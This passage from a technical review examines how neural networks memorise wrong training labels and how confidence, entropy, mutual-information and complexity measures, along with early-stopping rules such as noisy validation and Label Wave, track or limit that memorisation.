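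The results at ρ = 1 also fit this account. At that setting, uniform noise gives every image a label other than its true class, so a 3 can get any label except "3". The network learned this pattern and got only 0.5% of the test images right, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. In the runs that drew new labels from all ten classes, including the true one, it scored 10.1%.

Nakkiran and Bansal found the same mirroring with other kinds of noise. In one test, they kept each CIFAR-10 label with probability 0.5 and changed it to one of two wrong classes, fixed for each true class, with probabilities 0.2 and 0.3. On test images, the network mistook each class for the same two wrong classes in similar proportions. The errors on training and test images also stayed similar throughout training. When they stopped training early, the network had fitted little of the noise and reproduced little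 of it.

The conjecture fails for groups of networks that vote. Such a group comes much closer to the ideal classifier than its members do. We would expect this if each network's prediction resembles a separate draw from the noisy labels, because a vote among many draws picks the most common label. The two researchers also acknowledge that they cannot yet say exactly which data sets and classifiers the conjecture covers.

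Their experiments looked only at predicted classes, not at confidence. The results suggest that if we trained many networks, each on fresh data with 40% wrong labels, about 60% of them should predict the true class of a given test image. The pair's preliminary experiments support this for individual images. If so, a single network that gives its prediction a probability of 0.99 is far too confident, because that prediction partly depends on which training labels happened to be wrong.

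### Where the overconfidence appears

This overconfidence does not always show up in an average over the test set. Convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100 with uniform label noise can end up overconfident on mislabelled training images, underconfident on correctly labelled ones, and only slightly miscalibrated on test images. Accuracy here means agreement with the true class, even for mislabelled images. Before these networks start to fit the noise, their accuracy is much higher than their confidence on all three groups.

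The noise floor explains the early underconfidence. With ten classes and ρ = 0.4, a network that has learned the classes but no individual labels should have a confidence of about 0.6. If it classifies 96% of the test images correctly, it is underconfident by 36 percentage points relative to the true classes, although it is well calibrated for the noisy labels. Memorisation then raises its confidence and lowers its accuracy. If both changes continue, confidence and accuracy will meet, perhaps at 80%. The average calibration on test images looks excellent at that point, but accuracy has already fallen by 16 percentage points.

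A calibration check on clean test data can therefore mislead. The network looks worst calibrated when its predictions are most accurate, and it may look well calibrated after memorisation has made them considerably worse. Overconfidence on mislabelled training images is a much clearer sign of memorisation, but detecting it requires the true labels.

How overconfident a network becomes depends on how it is trained. Weight decay may have limited overconfidence in the CIFAR-100 networks, but Ranjan and colleagues' ResNet became increasingly overconfident on test images as it trained on the noisiest human labels. In *Dirichlet-Based Prediction Calibration for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) found overconfidence on test images even with DivideMix, a training method that tries to avoid memorisation. DivideMix treats examples with high loss as probably mislabelled and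 ignores their labels. Its reported accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 94.4% at a corruption rate of 0.5. A network can therefore be overconfident on test data even when it has avoided most of the damage from wrong labels.

### Larger networks and natural mistakes

Convolutional networks show the same decline as the perceptron trained on handwritten digits. *Fisher Rank Inflation* (2026) trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 at several rates of uniform label noise. More noise slowed early training, but at every rate the network eventually matched nearly all the labels it was given. Accuracy on clean test images fell as the noise rate rose. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had seen the same steady decline ten years earlier, with test error approaching 90% as the labels became completely random.

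Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's larger networks seem to contradict this, because they fitted the randomly labelled automobiles and hardly got worse at telling cats from dogs. Nakkiran and Bansal's conjecture could reconcile the results. A network that can easily distinguish automobiles from animals should confine the effect of the random labels to automobiles, and the test set contained only cats and dogs. Smaller networks may separate the groups less cleanly, so that some of the noise affects the animals too. If so, a larger network gives little protection when the wrong labels are spread over the same kinds of image it will have to classify.

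Natural labelling mistakes often depend on the image, which changes the noise floor. Suppose 40% of the labels are wrong overall, but all the mistakes are in one half of the images, where 80% of the labels are wrong. A network that can recognise the difficult half can be certain about the labels of the rest. With ten classes and mistakes spread evenly over the wrong ones, the noise floor drops from 1.55 to 1.13. Under uniform noise, a network could reach a training loss of 1.3 only by memorising labels, but here it could do so using only patterns that carry over to new images.

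Memorisation can still do harm under these conditions, and test error did rise in Ranjan and colleagues' runs with human labelling mistakes. Some of such a network's errors may come from general rules it learned, such as calling a certain kind of truck an automobile. We cannot tell how many from the training labels alone, because they don't distinguish a systematic mistake from a true pattern.

### When memorised noise does little harm

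Memorising wrong labels can reduce test accuracy. In experiments by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, test error rose steadily with the corruption rate, and Baygorrea and Gomes's networks came to make errors they had at first avoided, on up to two-thirds of the test set. *Reason to Rote* (2025) cites Zhang, Bengio and colleagues when it argues that extensive evidence shows memorising wrong labels is generally benign, but this is too strong as a general claim about accuracy. The paper studied models on reasoning tasks, including addition, and found that they stored the wrong answers by slightly shifting the activity of neurons they already used for the correct method, so the method could survive.

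Whether memorisation is benign depends on how strongly the stored labels affect predictions for other inputs. Nikolaou's best learner was designed to keep the stored labels separate from those predictions, and it lost almost no accuracy. An ordinary network has no such built-in separation, so the effect of its stored labels on other predictions depends on its architecture, data and training.

In *Understanding Generalization in Transformers*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) derived a condition for a simplified two-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Each input has two parts, a signal that indicates the class and a random vector that says nothing about it. With N training examples and a signal-to-noise ratio SNR, which compares the lengths of the two parts, the outcome depends on

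N · SNR²

If this quantity is large enough, the transformer learns the signal, and its test error approaches the share of flipped labels in the test data, which is the lowest error any classifier could achieve. If the quantity is too small, the transformer fits the random vectors instead. The training loss becomes small in both cases, but in the second case the test loss stays above a fixed level. This level is about 0.48 even when no labels are flipped, so harmful overfitting does not require label noise.

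The theorem is weaker evidence about false labels than it seems, because the paper's formal definition of the data makes the signal follow the observed label. When noise flips a label, the signal changes too, so the flipped example looks like an ordinary member of its new class and the transformer has no conflict between signal and label to memorise. The condition is more informative about when a network learns from the useful part of its inputs than about how it handles wrong labels.

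Arithmetic tasks give more direct evidence and show that the usual order of the two phases can reverse. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer networks on modular arithmetic with heavy label noise. The networks memorised the wrong labels faster than they fitted the correct ones, but they still developed an internal structure that represented the arithmetic rule. Fitting the wrong labels kept most of this structure from showing in the outputs. When the researchers extracted it by analysing the frequencies in the network, they got nearly perfect test accuracy with 80% of the labels wrong.

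Something similar can happen in image networks that have memorised random labels. Classifiers trained on such a network's internal layers, called probes, were once expected to overfit as well, so researchers avoided testing them. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* (2026) builds on evidence that probes can generalise better than the network itself. It compared two kinds of probe on networks including an 18-layer ResNet with high label noise. The better probe for that ResNet depended on the layer and the stage of training.

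A fall in test accuracy therefore does not prove that a network has lost what it learned in the first phase, but recovering that knowledge can be difficult. Liu and Lu's frequency analysis suits modular arithmetic because the rule is periodic. They also tried a general method that splits any network into a part that generalises and a part that memorises. The generalising part did better than the whole network, but not nearly as well as the frequency analysis. This suggests that the useful structure is spread over many neurons that also help to store the wrong labels.

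## What entropy measures of predictions show during training

We can compute the entropy of a network's predictions without labels, which makes it an attractive way to watch for memorisation. What we can learn from it depends on how we average it over the training set.

### Two ways to average

Suppose a network classifies ten digits, predicts each one equally often, and always gives the predicted digit a probability of one. Each prediction has zero entropy, so the mean entropy is zero. But if we average the predictions first, every digit gets a probability of 0.1, and the entropy of that average is ln 10, the maximum.

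From here on, entropies are fractions of their maximum, ln N, unless they carry the unit nats. Write pᵢ for the prediction on training example i, p̄ for the average of all n predictions, and S for the entropy of one set of probabilities. The two quantities are

mean entropy: S̄ = (1/n) Σᵢ S(pᵢ)

entropy of the average prediction: S(p̄)

The first measures how uncertain the network is about a typical image, and the second how evenly it spreads its predictions over the classes.

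The difference between them has an exact meaning. Pick a training example X at random, then draw a class Ŷ at random using the network's probabilities for that example. If we don't know which example came up, our uncertainty about Ŷ is the entropy of the average prediction. If we do know, it is on average the mean entropy. The reduction is the mutual information between inputs and predictions:

S(p̄) − S̄ = I(X; Ŷ) / ln N

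With ten classes, three simple networks give these values:

| Predictions | Mean entropy | Entropy of the average | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 0.1 for every class | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Certain of the same class every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Certain, with each class equally often | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the main runs of Baygorrea and Gomes, the entropy of the average prediction never fell below 0.993 at any corruption rate or epoch, so it gave almost no information about what the networks had learned.

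The training loss pulls the average prediction toward the label frequencies. This is because the output layer has a bias for each class, and the gradient on that bias is the average predicted probability of the class minus its share of the training labels. Each digit makes up between 9% and 11.2% of the training images, and adding uniform noise to the labels makes them even more balanced.

Because the entropy of the average prediction is so close to one, the mutual information is nearly one minus the mean entropy of the individual predictions. It therefore measures how sharp those predictions are.

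### Sharp predictions look alike

After 200 epochs, the mutual information was 0.999 with clean labels, and 0.993, 0.986, 0.974 and 0.943 at corruption rates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. The networks trained on clean labels classified 98.5% of the test images correctly and those trained at a corruption rate of 0.4 classified only 66% correctly, yet their mutual information differed by 0.013.

Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, found the same loss of contrast in convolutional networks. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with true labels, with completely random labels, and with random pixels in place of the images. Mean entropy on the training set fell close to zero in all three cases, although only the first contained patterns that would generalize to new images.

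Mutual information has the same weakness in clustering, where an algorithm sorts data into groups without labels. Maximising the mutual information between data and groups favours confident assignments and groups of equal size. *Generalised Mutual Information for Discriminative Clustering* (2022) gives an example with two Gaussian clouds, where a sharp boundary between them has the same mutual information as a sharp boundary in the wrong place, as long as each splits the data evenly. Ohl, Mattei and Precioso (2025), in *A tutorial on discriminative clustering and mutual information*, describe a more extreme case, in which the model assigns each data point to a group without using its position. Maximising mutual information then produces groups of equal size that need not correspond to anything in the data.

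The entropy of a single prediction also doesn't show whether the prediction is correct. It is zero whenever the model assigns probability one to a class, whether that class is right or wrong. *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models* (2020) therefore defines a modified entropy that uses the label and is zero if the class is right and infinite if it is wrong.

In *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) saw entropy on medical images fall steadily for correctly labelled examples and stay high for mislabelled ones. But a mislabelled picture of a mole and a difficult, correctly labelled one had nearly identical entropy curves. They therefore count entropy as positive when the predicted class matches the given label and as negative when it doesn't.

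At any single point in training, neither measure can identify a false label that the network has already memorised, because both compare the prediction with the training label, and the two now agree. If the network is certain that a 3 labelled "4" is a 4, the modified and signed entropy are both zero, just as they are for an equally certain prediction on a correctly labelled 4. Li and colleagues add up the signed entropy over all epochs, so a false label that differed from the network's predictions for much of training can still stand out after the network has memorised it.

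### The information budget

Baygorrea and Gomes had corrupted the data themselves, so they had the true labels and used them to split the mutual information into three parts. Let Y be the true class of a randomly chosen training example and Ỹ its training label, which may be wrong. Suppose we want to guess Ŷ, a class drawn from the network's output, and we learn facts about the example one at a time.

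1. At first we know nothing about the example, and our uncertainty is H(Ŷ), the entropy of the average prediction.
2. We learn the true class, which lowers the uncertainty to H(Ŷ | Y). The reduction, I(Ŷ; Y), is the information that the predictions carry about the true labels.
3. We learn the training label, which lowers it to H(Ŷ | Y, Ỹ). The reduction, I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y), is the information about the noise.
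4. We learn exactly which image it is, which lowers it to H(Ŷ | X). The reduction, I(Ŷ; X | Y, Ỹ), is the remaining variation, meaning differences between predictions for images that share both a true class and a training label.

The uncertainty left at the end is the network's own, the mean entropy. Adding up the steps and dividing by ln N gives the budget:

S(p̄) = S̄ + [ I(Ŷ; Y) + I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) + I(Ŷ; X | Y, Ỹ) ] / ln N

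This holds exactly for any set of predictions. The noise term is positive only if the predictions for images of the same class vary with their training labels. Under uniform or pair-flip noise, a network can produce this variation only by memorising labels, apart from small chance correlations.

Here is the budget for five idealised networks with ten equally common classes and uniform noise at ρ = 0.4:

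| Network | Remaining uncertainty | True labels | Noise | Remaining variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives every class the same probability | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Makes the best forecast without memorising | 0.674 | 0.326 | 0 | 0 |
| Is certain of every true class | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Has memorised every training label | 0 | 0.326 | 0.674 | 0 |
| Is certain of classes unrelated to either label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

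The last three networks have the same mean entropy and the same entropy of the average prediction. One is a perfect classifier, one has memorised all the noise, and one makes meaningless predictions. No calculation from these two entropies alone can distinguish them.

The values 0.326 and 0.674 follow from the noise. Given the true class, the training label still has an entropy of 1.55 nats, the noise floor from earlier, which is 0.674 of the maximum. If the predictions copy the labels exactly, 0.674 is therefore information about the noise and 0.326 is information about the true class. The best forecast without memorising also has 0.326 for the true class, but its other 0.674 is justified uncertainty, which complete memorisation replaces with information about the noise.

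The trained networks came close to the values for complete memorisation. The remaining variation in this table is the measured mutual information minus the other two terms.

| ρ | True labels, if memorisation is complete | True labels, measured | Noise, if memorisation is complete | Noise, measured | Remaining variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.592 | 0.590 | 0.408 | 0.382 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.326 | 0.325 | 0.674 | 0.627 | 0.03 |
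| 0.6 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.865 | 0.786 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.980 | 0.846 | 0.08 |

The agreement for the true labels is almost guaranteed, because these networks matched 96% to 99% of their training labels. The shortfall in the noise term grows with the corruption rate, because the networks had not quite finished memorising the labels and their predictions were still somewhat uncertain. Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent fit nearly every label, and their noise term reached 0.970 at ρ = 0.8.

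Early in training, information about the true labels made up most of the budget. The noise term grew later, during memorisation, and the remaining variation was large for a while. We would expect this if the network had memorised some of the 3s labelled "4" but still recognised others as 3s.

A network's predictions can contain information about the true class even when they are wrong. In the runs where every training label was wrong, the networks classified almost no test images correctly, but the mutual information between their test predictions and the true classes was 0.040, close to the 0.046 for the training labels. A prediction of "7" was good evidence that the digit was not a 7. When the new labels came from all ten classes, including the true one, the mutual information was only 0.002.

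The budget covers only the network's outputs. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the hidden layers may contain more information about the true classes. *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization* used probes to follow this information through training. In most of the networks, probe accuracy and network accuracy rose together to an early peak. The network's accuracy then dropped considerably, while the probes on the best layers usually lost less and levelled off at a higher accuracy.

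### Memorisation information

The largest possible noise term depends on the corruption rate, so Baygorrea and Gomes divide by that maximum to get a measure they call memorisation information:

M_I = I(Ŷ; Ỹ | Y) / H(Ỹ | Y)

The ratio is 0 if the predictions reveal nothing about the noise and 1 if they reveal everything. At ρ = 0.4, the measured value is 0.627 and the maximum possible is 0.674, so the ratio is 0.93.

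Memorisation information can be lower than the fraction of false labels that the network has memorised. For example, a network at ρ = 0.4 that predicts half of the false labels and the true class for every other image has a memorisation information of only 0.43, because the training label is still uncertain when the network predicts the true class. The two measures therefore reach one half at different times. Based on predicted classes, the memorised fraction reached one half at epoch 20 and memorisation information at epoch 23 when ρ was 0.4. At ρ = 0.8, they reached it at epochs 23 and 34, respectively.

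Baygorrea and Gomes also derived a lower bound from the training accuracy, using a standard result called Fano's inequality. Suppose we use the network's prediction as our guess of the training label, and let e be the share of guesses that are wrong. The uncertainty left about the label then has two parts. We don't know whether the guess is right, which accounts for at most h(e) = −e ln e − (1 − e) ln(1 − e). In the share e of cases where it is wrong, we don't know which of the other N − 1 labels is correct, which adds at most ln(N − 1) per case. Any uncertainty beyond that must have been removed by the prediction. For uniform noise, with e no larger than (N − 1)/N,

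M_I ≥ 1 − [ h(e) + e ln(N − 1) ] / H(Ỹ | Y)

For the network that memorised half of the false labels at ρ = 0.4, e is 0.2, and the bound is 0.39, a little below the true value of 0.43.

The memorised fraction gives no corresponding upper bound on memorisation information. A network could replace every false label with another wrong class, predicting "5" for every 3 labelled "4", "6" for every 3 labelled "5", and so on through the nine wrong classes. Its memorised fraction would be zero because it never repeats a false label, but anyone who knows the true class and the code could work out every training label from its predictions, so its memorisation information would be 1.

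During the memorisation phase under uniform noise, memorisation information averaged only 0.03 to 0.04 above its lower bound. In these experiments, it therefore provided little information beyond the training accuracies on correctly labelled and mislabelled images.

The main advantage of memorisation information is that it stays near zero when a network matches false labels by chance. Under pair-flip noise at ρ = 0.4, the networks predicted 21% of the false labels after one epoch. But they were classifying many digits as the next digit whether or not the label was wrong, which alone would match 19% of the false labels. Memorisation information was 0.003. Subtracting the chance level from the memorised fraction also fixes most of this problem.

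To check the measure, Baygorrea and Gomes gave the test images fresh noisy labels. The networks could not have memorised these labels, which were not used in training, so the true value of memorisation information is zero. After 200 epochs, the test estimates were 0.014 to 0.031 under uniform noise, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 on the training set. The test estimates were slightly positive because predictions and labels always correlate a little by chance in a finite sample. After correcting for this, every test value was within 0.0034 of zero. The check was designed to give a result near zero, so it shows that the estimate works as intended, but not that the training value is the best measure of memorisation.

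Memorisation information is hard to use outside such experiments because calculating it requires the true class of every training image, and anyone who had those could correct the labels instead. If labelling mistakes depend on the image, a network can also learn a general rule for where they occur, and the noise term then includes that rule as well as anything the network has memorised.

Harutyunyan, Reing and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Generalization by Controlling Label-Noise Information in Neural Network Weights*, had earlier measured the information about labels that a network's weights hold, instead of its predictions. With w for the weights and **x** and **y** for all the training inputs and labels, they use the following formula for the cross-entropy loss, added up over the training set and averaged over possible training sets:

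loss = H(**y** | **x**) − I(w; **y** | **x**) + mismatch

The first term is the noise floor for the whole set. The mismatch is a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the network's, so it can't be negative. The loss can fall below this floor only through the middle term, the information about the labels that the inputs do not provide. Memorising labels therefore directly lowers cross-entropy whenever the labels contain noise.

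The formula also gives a lower bound on how much information the weights store about the label noise, without requiring the true label of each example. At ρ = 0.4 the loss floor is 1.55 nats per example, so if a training method typically reaches a loss of 0.05, the weights must store at least 1.50 nats per example about the noise. Calculating this bound requires knowing the loss floor, which depends on the rate and type of noise.

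Harutyunyan and colleagues used Fano's inequality to calculate the minimum number of training errors a network must make if its weights hold little information about the labels beyond what the inputs provide. With ten classes and 80% of the labels wrong, a network whose weights hold none of this information must mispredict at least 80% of its training labels on average. If the weights hold one bit (0.69 nats) per example, the minimum drops to 40.5%.

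### Entropy across several networks

The entropy difference can also compare networks instead of inputs. For a single image, it is the entropy of the networks' average prediction minus the mean entropy of their individual predictions, which is called the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities and large when each is confident about a different class. *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) uses a similar difference to choose which examples to label next, picking those on which plausible versions of a model disagree most.

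Attri and Guth measured this disagreement among 20 convolutional networks for each of their three kinds of training data. The networks in each group differed only in their starting weights. By the end of training, the networks in every group agreed almost perfectly on the training examples. On new images, the networks trained with true labels still agreed fairly well. Those trained with random labels became more confident and disagreed more, and their accuracy stayed near chance. The class such a network predicted for a new image depended on its starting weights, and over many starts each class came up about equally often. The networks trained on random pixels disagreed even more, about as much as 20 independent random choices would.

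Disagreement on new images therefore separated cases that looked the same in the training entropy. Measuring it requires no labels, but it does require training several networks. Disagreement also tracks test error from any cause, not only from wrong labels. Attri and Guth compared only fully random data with the original labels, so their results don't show how well disagreement would reveal a smaller share of wrong labels.

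### Statistical complexity

Because entropy changes in one direction as predictions sharpen, Baygorrea and Gomes also tried a measure that rises and then falls. López-Ruiz, Mancini and Calbet, in *A Statistical Measure of Complexity*, proposed it for physical systems. They reasoned that a perfect crystal and an ideal gas are both simple, although the crystal is completely ordered and the gas completely disordered. A measure of complexity should be zero for both, so they multiplied entropy by the distance from a uniform distribution. For a softmax output, Baygorrea and Gomes use

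C(p) = S(p) · D(p), where D(p) = Σₖ (pₖ − 1/N)² / (1 − 1/N)

D is 0 for a uniform prediction and 1 for a certain one. With ten classes and nine equal rivals to the leading class, the values are:

| Confidence | Entropy S | Distance D | Complexity C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.933 | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| 0.6 | 0.674 | 0.309 | 0.208 |
| 0.76 | 0.468 | 0.538 | 0.252 |
| 0.95 | 0.134 | 0.892 | 0.119 |
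| 0.999 | 0.004 | 0.998 | 0.004 |

Complexity is highest at a confidence of about 0.76, so we expect a network's mean complexity to rise and then fall as it trains and its confidence grows. This raises the question of whether the peak marks the start of memorisation.

Feldman and Crutchfield argue in *Measures of Statistical Complexity* that a quantity doesn't necessarily measure structure just because it vanishes at perfect order and perfect disorder, since many quantities do. When they changed the definition of complexity so that it grew sensibly with the size of a physical system, the result depended only on the system's randomness. Two systems with completely different structures could then have the same complexity.

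Under uniform noise, the peak came before the memorisation phase at low corruption rates and during it at high ones. This phase starts when a network predicts 10% of the false labels and ends when it predicts 90%. The justified confidence is the confidence of the best forecast possible without memorising. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| ρ | Epoch of the complexity peak | Memorisation phase (epochs) | Mean confidence at the peak | Justified confidence |
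|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | – | 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 3.7 | 11–44 | 0.74 | 0.8 |
| 0.4 | 5.7 | 12–45 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 19.8 | 12–50 | 0.58 | 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 31.8 | 10–72 | 0.61 | 0.2 |

At the two highest rates, the peak typically came within an epoch or two of the point where mean confidence first reached 0.6. Baygorrea and Gomes say that they cannot separate the effects of confidence and memorisation there, because both rise together. The last two columns may explain why the timing changes. At ρ = 0.2 and 0.4, a network can reach, or nearly reach, the confidence at which complexity peaks by learning only the true classes and the amount of noise. At ρ = 0.6 and 0.8, it has to memorise labels to become that confident. A peak tied to confidence would therefore come before memorisation at the two lower rates and during it at the two higher ones, even if it had no direct connection with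 memorisation.

The results for pair-flip noise fit this explanation. Here the justified confidence was never below 0.6, confidence rose quickly, and complexity typically peaked in the first or second epoch at every corruption rate.

Mean confidence does not fully determine when complexity peaks, though. If every image had the same confidence, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other classes, complexity would peak when that confidence reached 0.76. At ρ = 0.4, mean confidence typically reached this level at epoch 22, but the median peak was at epoch 6.5. Confidence varies widely between images, and its distribution also affects when complexity peaks.

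Temperature affects a network's confidence but not its predicted classes, so changing it is a simple test of whether the peak marks a real change in what the network has learned. When Baygorrea and Gomes recalculated complexity with temperatures of 0.5 and 2, the peak typically moved by 1 to 21.5 epochs, depending on the corruption rate and the temperature. The order in which the runs peaked also changed too much to meet the standard they had set in advance.

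This was one of ten hypotheses the researchers wrote down before the main runs. Five held, four failed, and one could not be tested as planned. Besides the temperature test, one failure came from comparing repeated runs. Plots of mean entropy against mean distance from uniform differed more between some runs at the same corruption rate than between some runs at different rates. The researchers also expected the variation among predictions for images with the same training label to peak during memorisation, but it did so in only 55% of runs. The fourth failed hypothesis concerned the detection of wrong labels. Some of the hypotheses that held were easy to satisfy. One required only that the memorised fraction and memorisation information rise and fall together, and both mostly rise throughout training.

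One hypothesis was that complexity would no longer distinguish networks trained on noisy labels from those trained on clean ones after both had fitted all their labels. This couldn't be tested as planned because none of the main runs with wrong labels fitted all their labels, so the test used the runs with stochastic gradient descent instead. In those runs, complexity still separated the two groups perfectly at epoch 200, averaging 0.0004 with clean labels, 0.0039 at ρ = 0.2 and 0.0080 at ρ = 0.8.

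All of these values are very small, but entropy can be ten or twenty times higher after training on noisy labels, even though the predictions look equally certain on the usual scale from 0 to 1. Complexity is almost the same as entropy here because D is close to 1 when predictions are nearly certain.

Much of this difference reflects how long the networks kept training after they had fitted their labels. Networks with clean labels typically fitted them by epoch 18, while those with wrong labels did so only between epochs 113 and 122. By epoch 200, the networks with clean labels had therefore had much more time to become more certain. Among networks with the same training loss, complexity was only 1.2 to 1.8 times higher with wrong labels, though it still separated the two groups almost perfectly. This comparison did not remove the effect of training time either, because the networks reached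 the same loss at very different epochs.

Someone training a single network has no clean-label counterpart to compare it with, so a mean complexity of 0.004 could come from wrong labels or from shorter training. The complexity figures also come from a single small architecture trained on two small image collections with artificial noise. Larger networks or natural labelling mistakes could change the size of the difference and the timing of the peak.

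## Confidence and entropy as signals for stopping training and finding wrong labels

Even if confidence and entropy cannot show what a network has learned, they may be good enough for engineers who suspect wrong labels to decide when to stop training and which labels to check or remove.

Most stopping rules follow the same procedure. After each epoch, the engineer saves the network's weights and computes a score, then restores the weights with the best score when training ends. The engineer can save time by stopping once the score has not improved for a set number of epochs, called the patience. The rules differ in which score they use.

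### Stopping when the labels are mostly correct

The traditional score for deciding when to stop training is the loss on validation data. Overconfidence alone can make this loss rise, so it may reach its lowest point while the network is still getting better at separating the classes. In tests by Berta and colleagues on tabular data, validation loss reached its best value earlier on average than any other score they compared, while the lowest validation error came late.

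Validation error avoids this problem by ignoring confidence, but it counts a wrong prediction the same whether the network gave the true class a probability of 0.49 or 0.01. With 1,000 validation examples, it also moves in steps of 0.1 percentage points, so several epochs may have the same error.

Berta and colleagues' own rule still uses the probabilities but removes general overconfidence. After each epoch, the engineer finds the temperature that gives the lowest validation loss and records that loss. At the end of training, the engineer keeps the model from the epoch with the lowest recorded loss, together with its temperature. The search for each temperature is quick because the loss is a convex function of the inverse temperature, so repeatedly halving an interval leads to the minimum. Fitting the temperature and measuring the loss on the same examples worked as well as cross-validation,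 perhaps because fitting a single number causes little overfitting.

The group trained image networks ten times on each of several datasets, holding out 10% of each training set for validation. These are the averages for an 18-layer ResNet. All losses are calculated after temperature scaling, so they differ only because of the chosen epoch.

| Score used to choose the epoch | CIFAR-10 test loss | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 test loss | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
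|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | 0.161 | 94.6% | 1.015 | 73.2% |
| Validation error | 0.155 | 95.1% | 1.001 | 73.1% |
| Validation loss after temperature scaling | 0.154 | 95.1% | 0.983 | 73.0% |

On CIFAR-10, choosing by plain validation loss lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. On CIFAR-100, the accuracies were practically the same, but choosing by the scaled loss gave a test loss about 3% lower. Results were similar with a wider network, and on a collection of house-number photographs the rules gave nearly the same results.

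Berta and colleagues also tried the rule on 196 tabular data sets. Its advantage became clear at about 10,000 examples, which left 1,600 for validation. On smaller data sets, the results were too noisy to show whether the plain or the scaled loss worked better. Choosing the epoch by validation error often gave a poor test loss, even after temperature scaling.

### Validation labels that are also wrong

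If many training labels are wrong, labels held out from the same data will be wrong just as often. Engineers can still use them by choosing the epoch at which the network predicts the largest share of the held-out labels, right or wrong. This sounds circular, but the network has never trained on these labels and cannot have memorised them. Under uniform noise, a network with a true accuracy of a agrees with a share of

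a(1 − ρ) + (1 − a) · ρ/(N − 1)

The first term counts correct predictions on examples with correct labels, and the second counts wrong predictions that happen to match a wrong label. The share rises with a as long as ρ is below (N − 1)/N, which is 0.9 for ten classes, so apart from sampling error, the network that agrees with more of the noisy labels is also more accurate.

Noise weakens the signal. With ten classes, a drop of 10 percentage points in true accuracy lowers the agreement by 5.6 points at ρ = 0.4 but only 1.1 points at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, a measurement on 1,000 examples has a standard error of about 1.2 points, so a larger validation set helps considerably.

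Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* that a noisy validation set is reliable for choosing between models when the noise depends only on the true class. But it cannot rank every pair of imperfect networks correctly. Under pair-flip noise at ρ = 0.4, a network that is right on 80% of images and never mistakes a class for its partner agrees with 48% of the noisy labels. A network that is right on only 70%, but always picks the partner class when it is wrong, agrees with 54%. A perfect classifier would still score highest, at 60%.

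The rule often works well in practice. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (2024) found that noisy validation accuracy reliably predicted accuracy on correct labels across standard image datasets, including under asymmetric noise. Ma, Hou and colleagues tested the rule on microscope images of nine types of bowel tissue in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025). To create image-dependent noise, they trained a network on correctly labelled images and sampled false labels according to the probabilities it gave to the wrong classes, so most of the false labels were plausible. The table gives test accuracy for networks trained with plain cross-entropy.

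| Label noise | Best epoch | Epoch chosen by noisy validation | Last epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 20% | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| Uniform, 50% | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Uniform, 90% | 13.4% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| Image-dependent, 50% | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Image-dependent, 90% | 20.8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

At 50% label noise, the rule saved 20 to 41 percentage points. At 90% it failed, and under image-dependent noise it did worse than training to the end. With nine classes and 90% of the labels wrong, evenly spread noise would give each wrong class 11.25% of the labels and the true class only 10%, so agreement with the labels would no longer favour the true class.

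The rule also fell further short of the best epoch when Ma and colleagues combined it with training methods designed for noisy labels. At 50% uniform noise, the epoch it chose for DivideMix was 5.1 points below the best one. The gap was the same for Co-teaching, in which two networks pick low-loss examples for each other to train on. With plain cross-entropy, the gap was only 0.8 points.

### Counting changed predictions

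Holding out examples leaves fewer for training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, proposed a rule called Label Wave that needs only the network's predictions on its training set. With ŷᵢ(t) for the predicted class of example i after epoch t, it counts how many predictions have changed since the previous epoch:

PC(t) = number of examples with ŷᵢ(t) ≠ ŷᵢ(t − 1)

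The rule averages this count over the last k epochs and keeps the weights from the point where the average first reaches a minimum. While the network learns patterns that many images share, its predictions settle and the count falls. When it starts to memorise false labels, the count rises. Some of this rise comes from the mislabelled images, but Yuan and colleagues found that fitting false labels also disturbed predictions on correctly labelled ones. After the turning point, the network failed to predict more than half of the correctly labelled images consistently over eight epochs.

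Label Wave chose an epoch with test accuracy less than one percentage point below that of the best epoch in all 42 settings, which varied the data, noise, network and optimiser. On CIFAR-10 with 40% uniform noise, it reached 81.6%, compared with 80.3% when 5% of the data was held out for validation and 77.4% when 30% was. Part of this advantage comes from the additional training data. When both methods used equally small sets of examples, the count of changed predictions also ranked the epochs more accurately than held-out labels did.

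### Comparing the rules on the same runs

Baygorrea and Gomes compared several stopping rules on their handwritten-digit runs. One stopped training at the peak of mean statistical complexity, which is the product of entropy and distance from the uniform distribution. This rule also needs neither labels nor held-out data. Another stopped training when the training loss had fallen by less than 1% over five epochs. They used half of the test images for validation, with fresh noisy labels, and measured true accuracy on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each rule lost compared with the best epoch, averaged over ten runs with uniform label noise.

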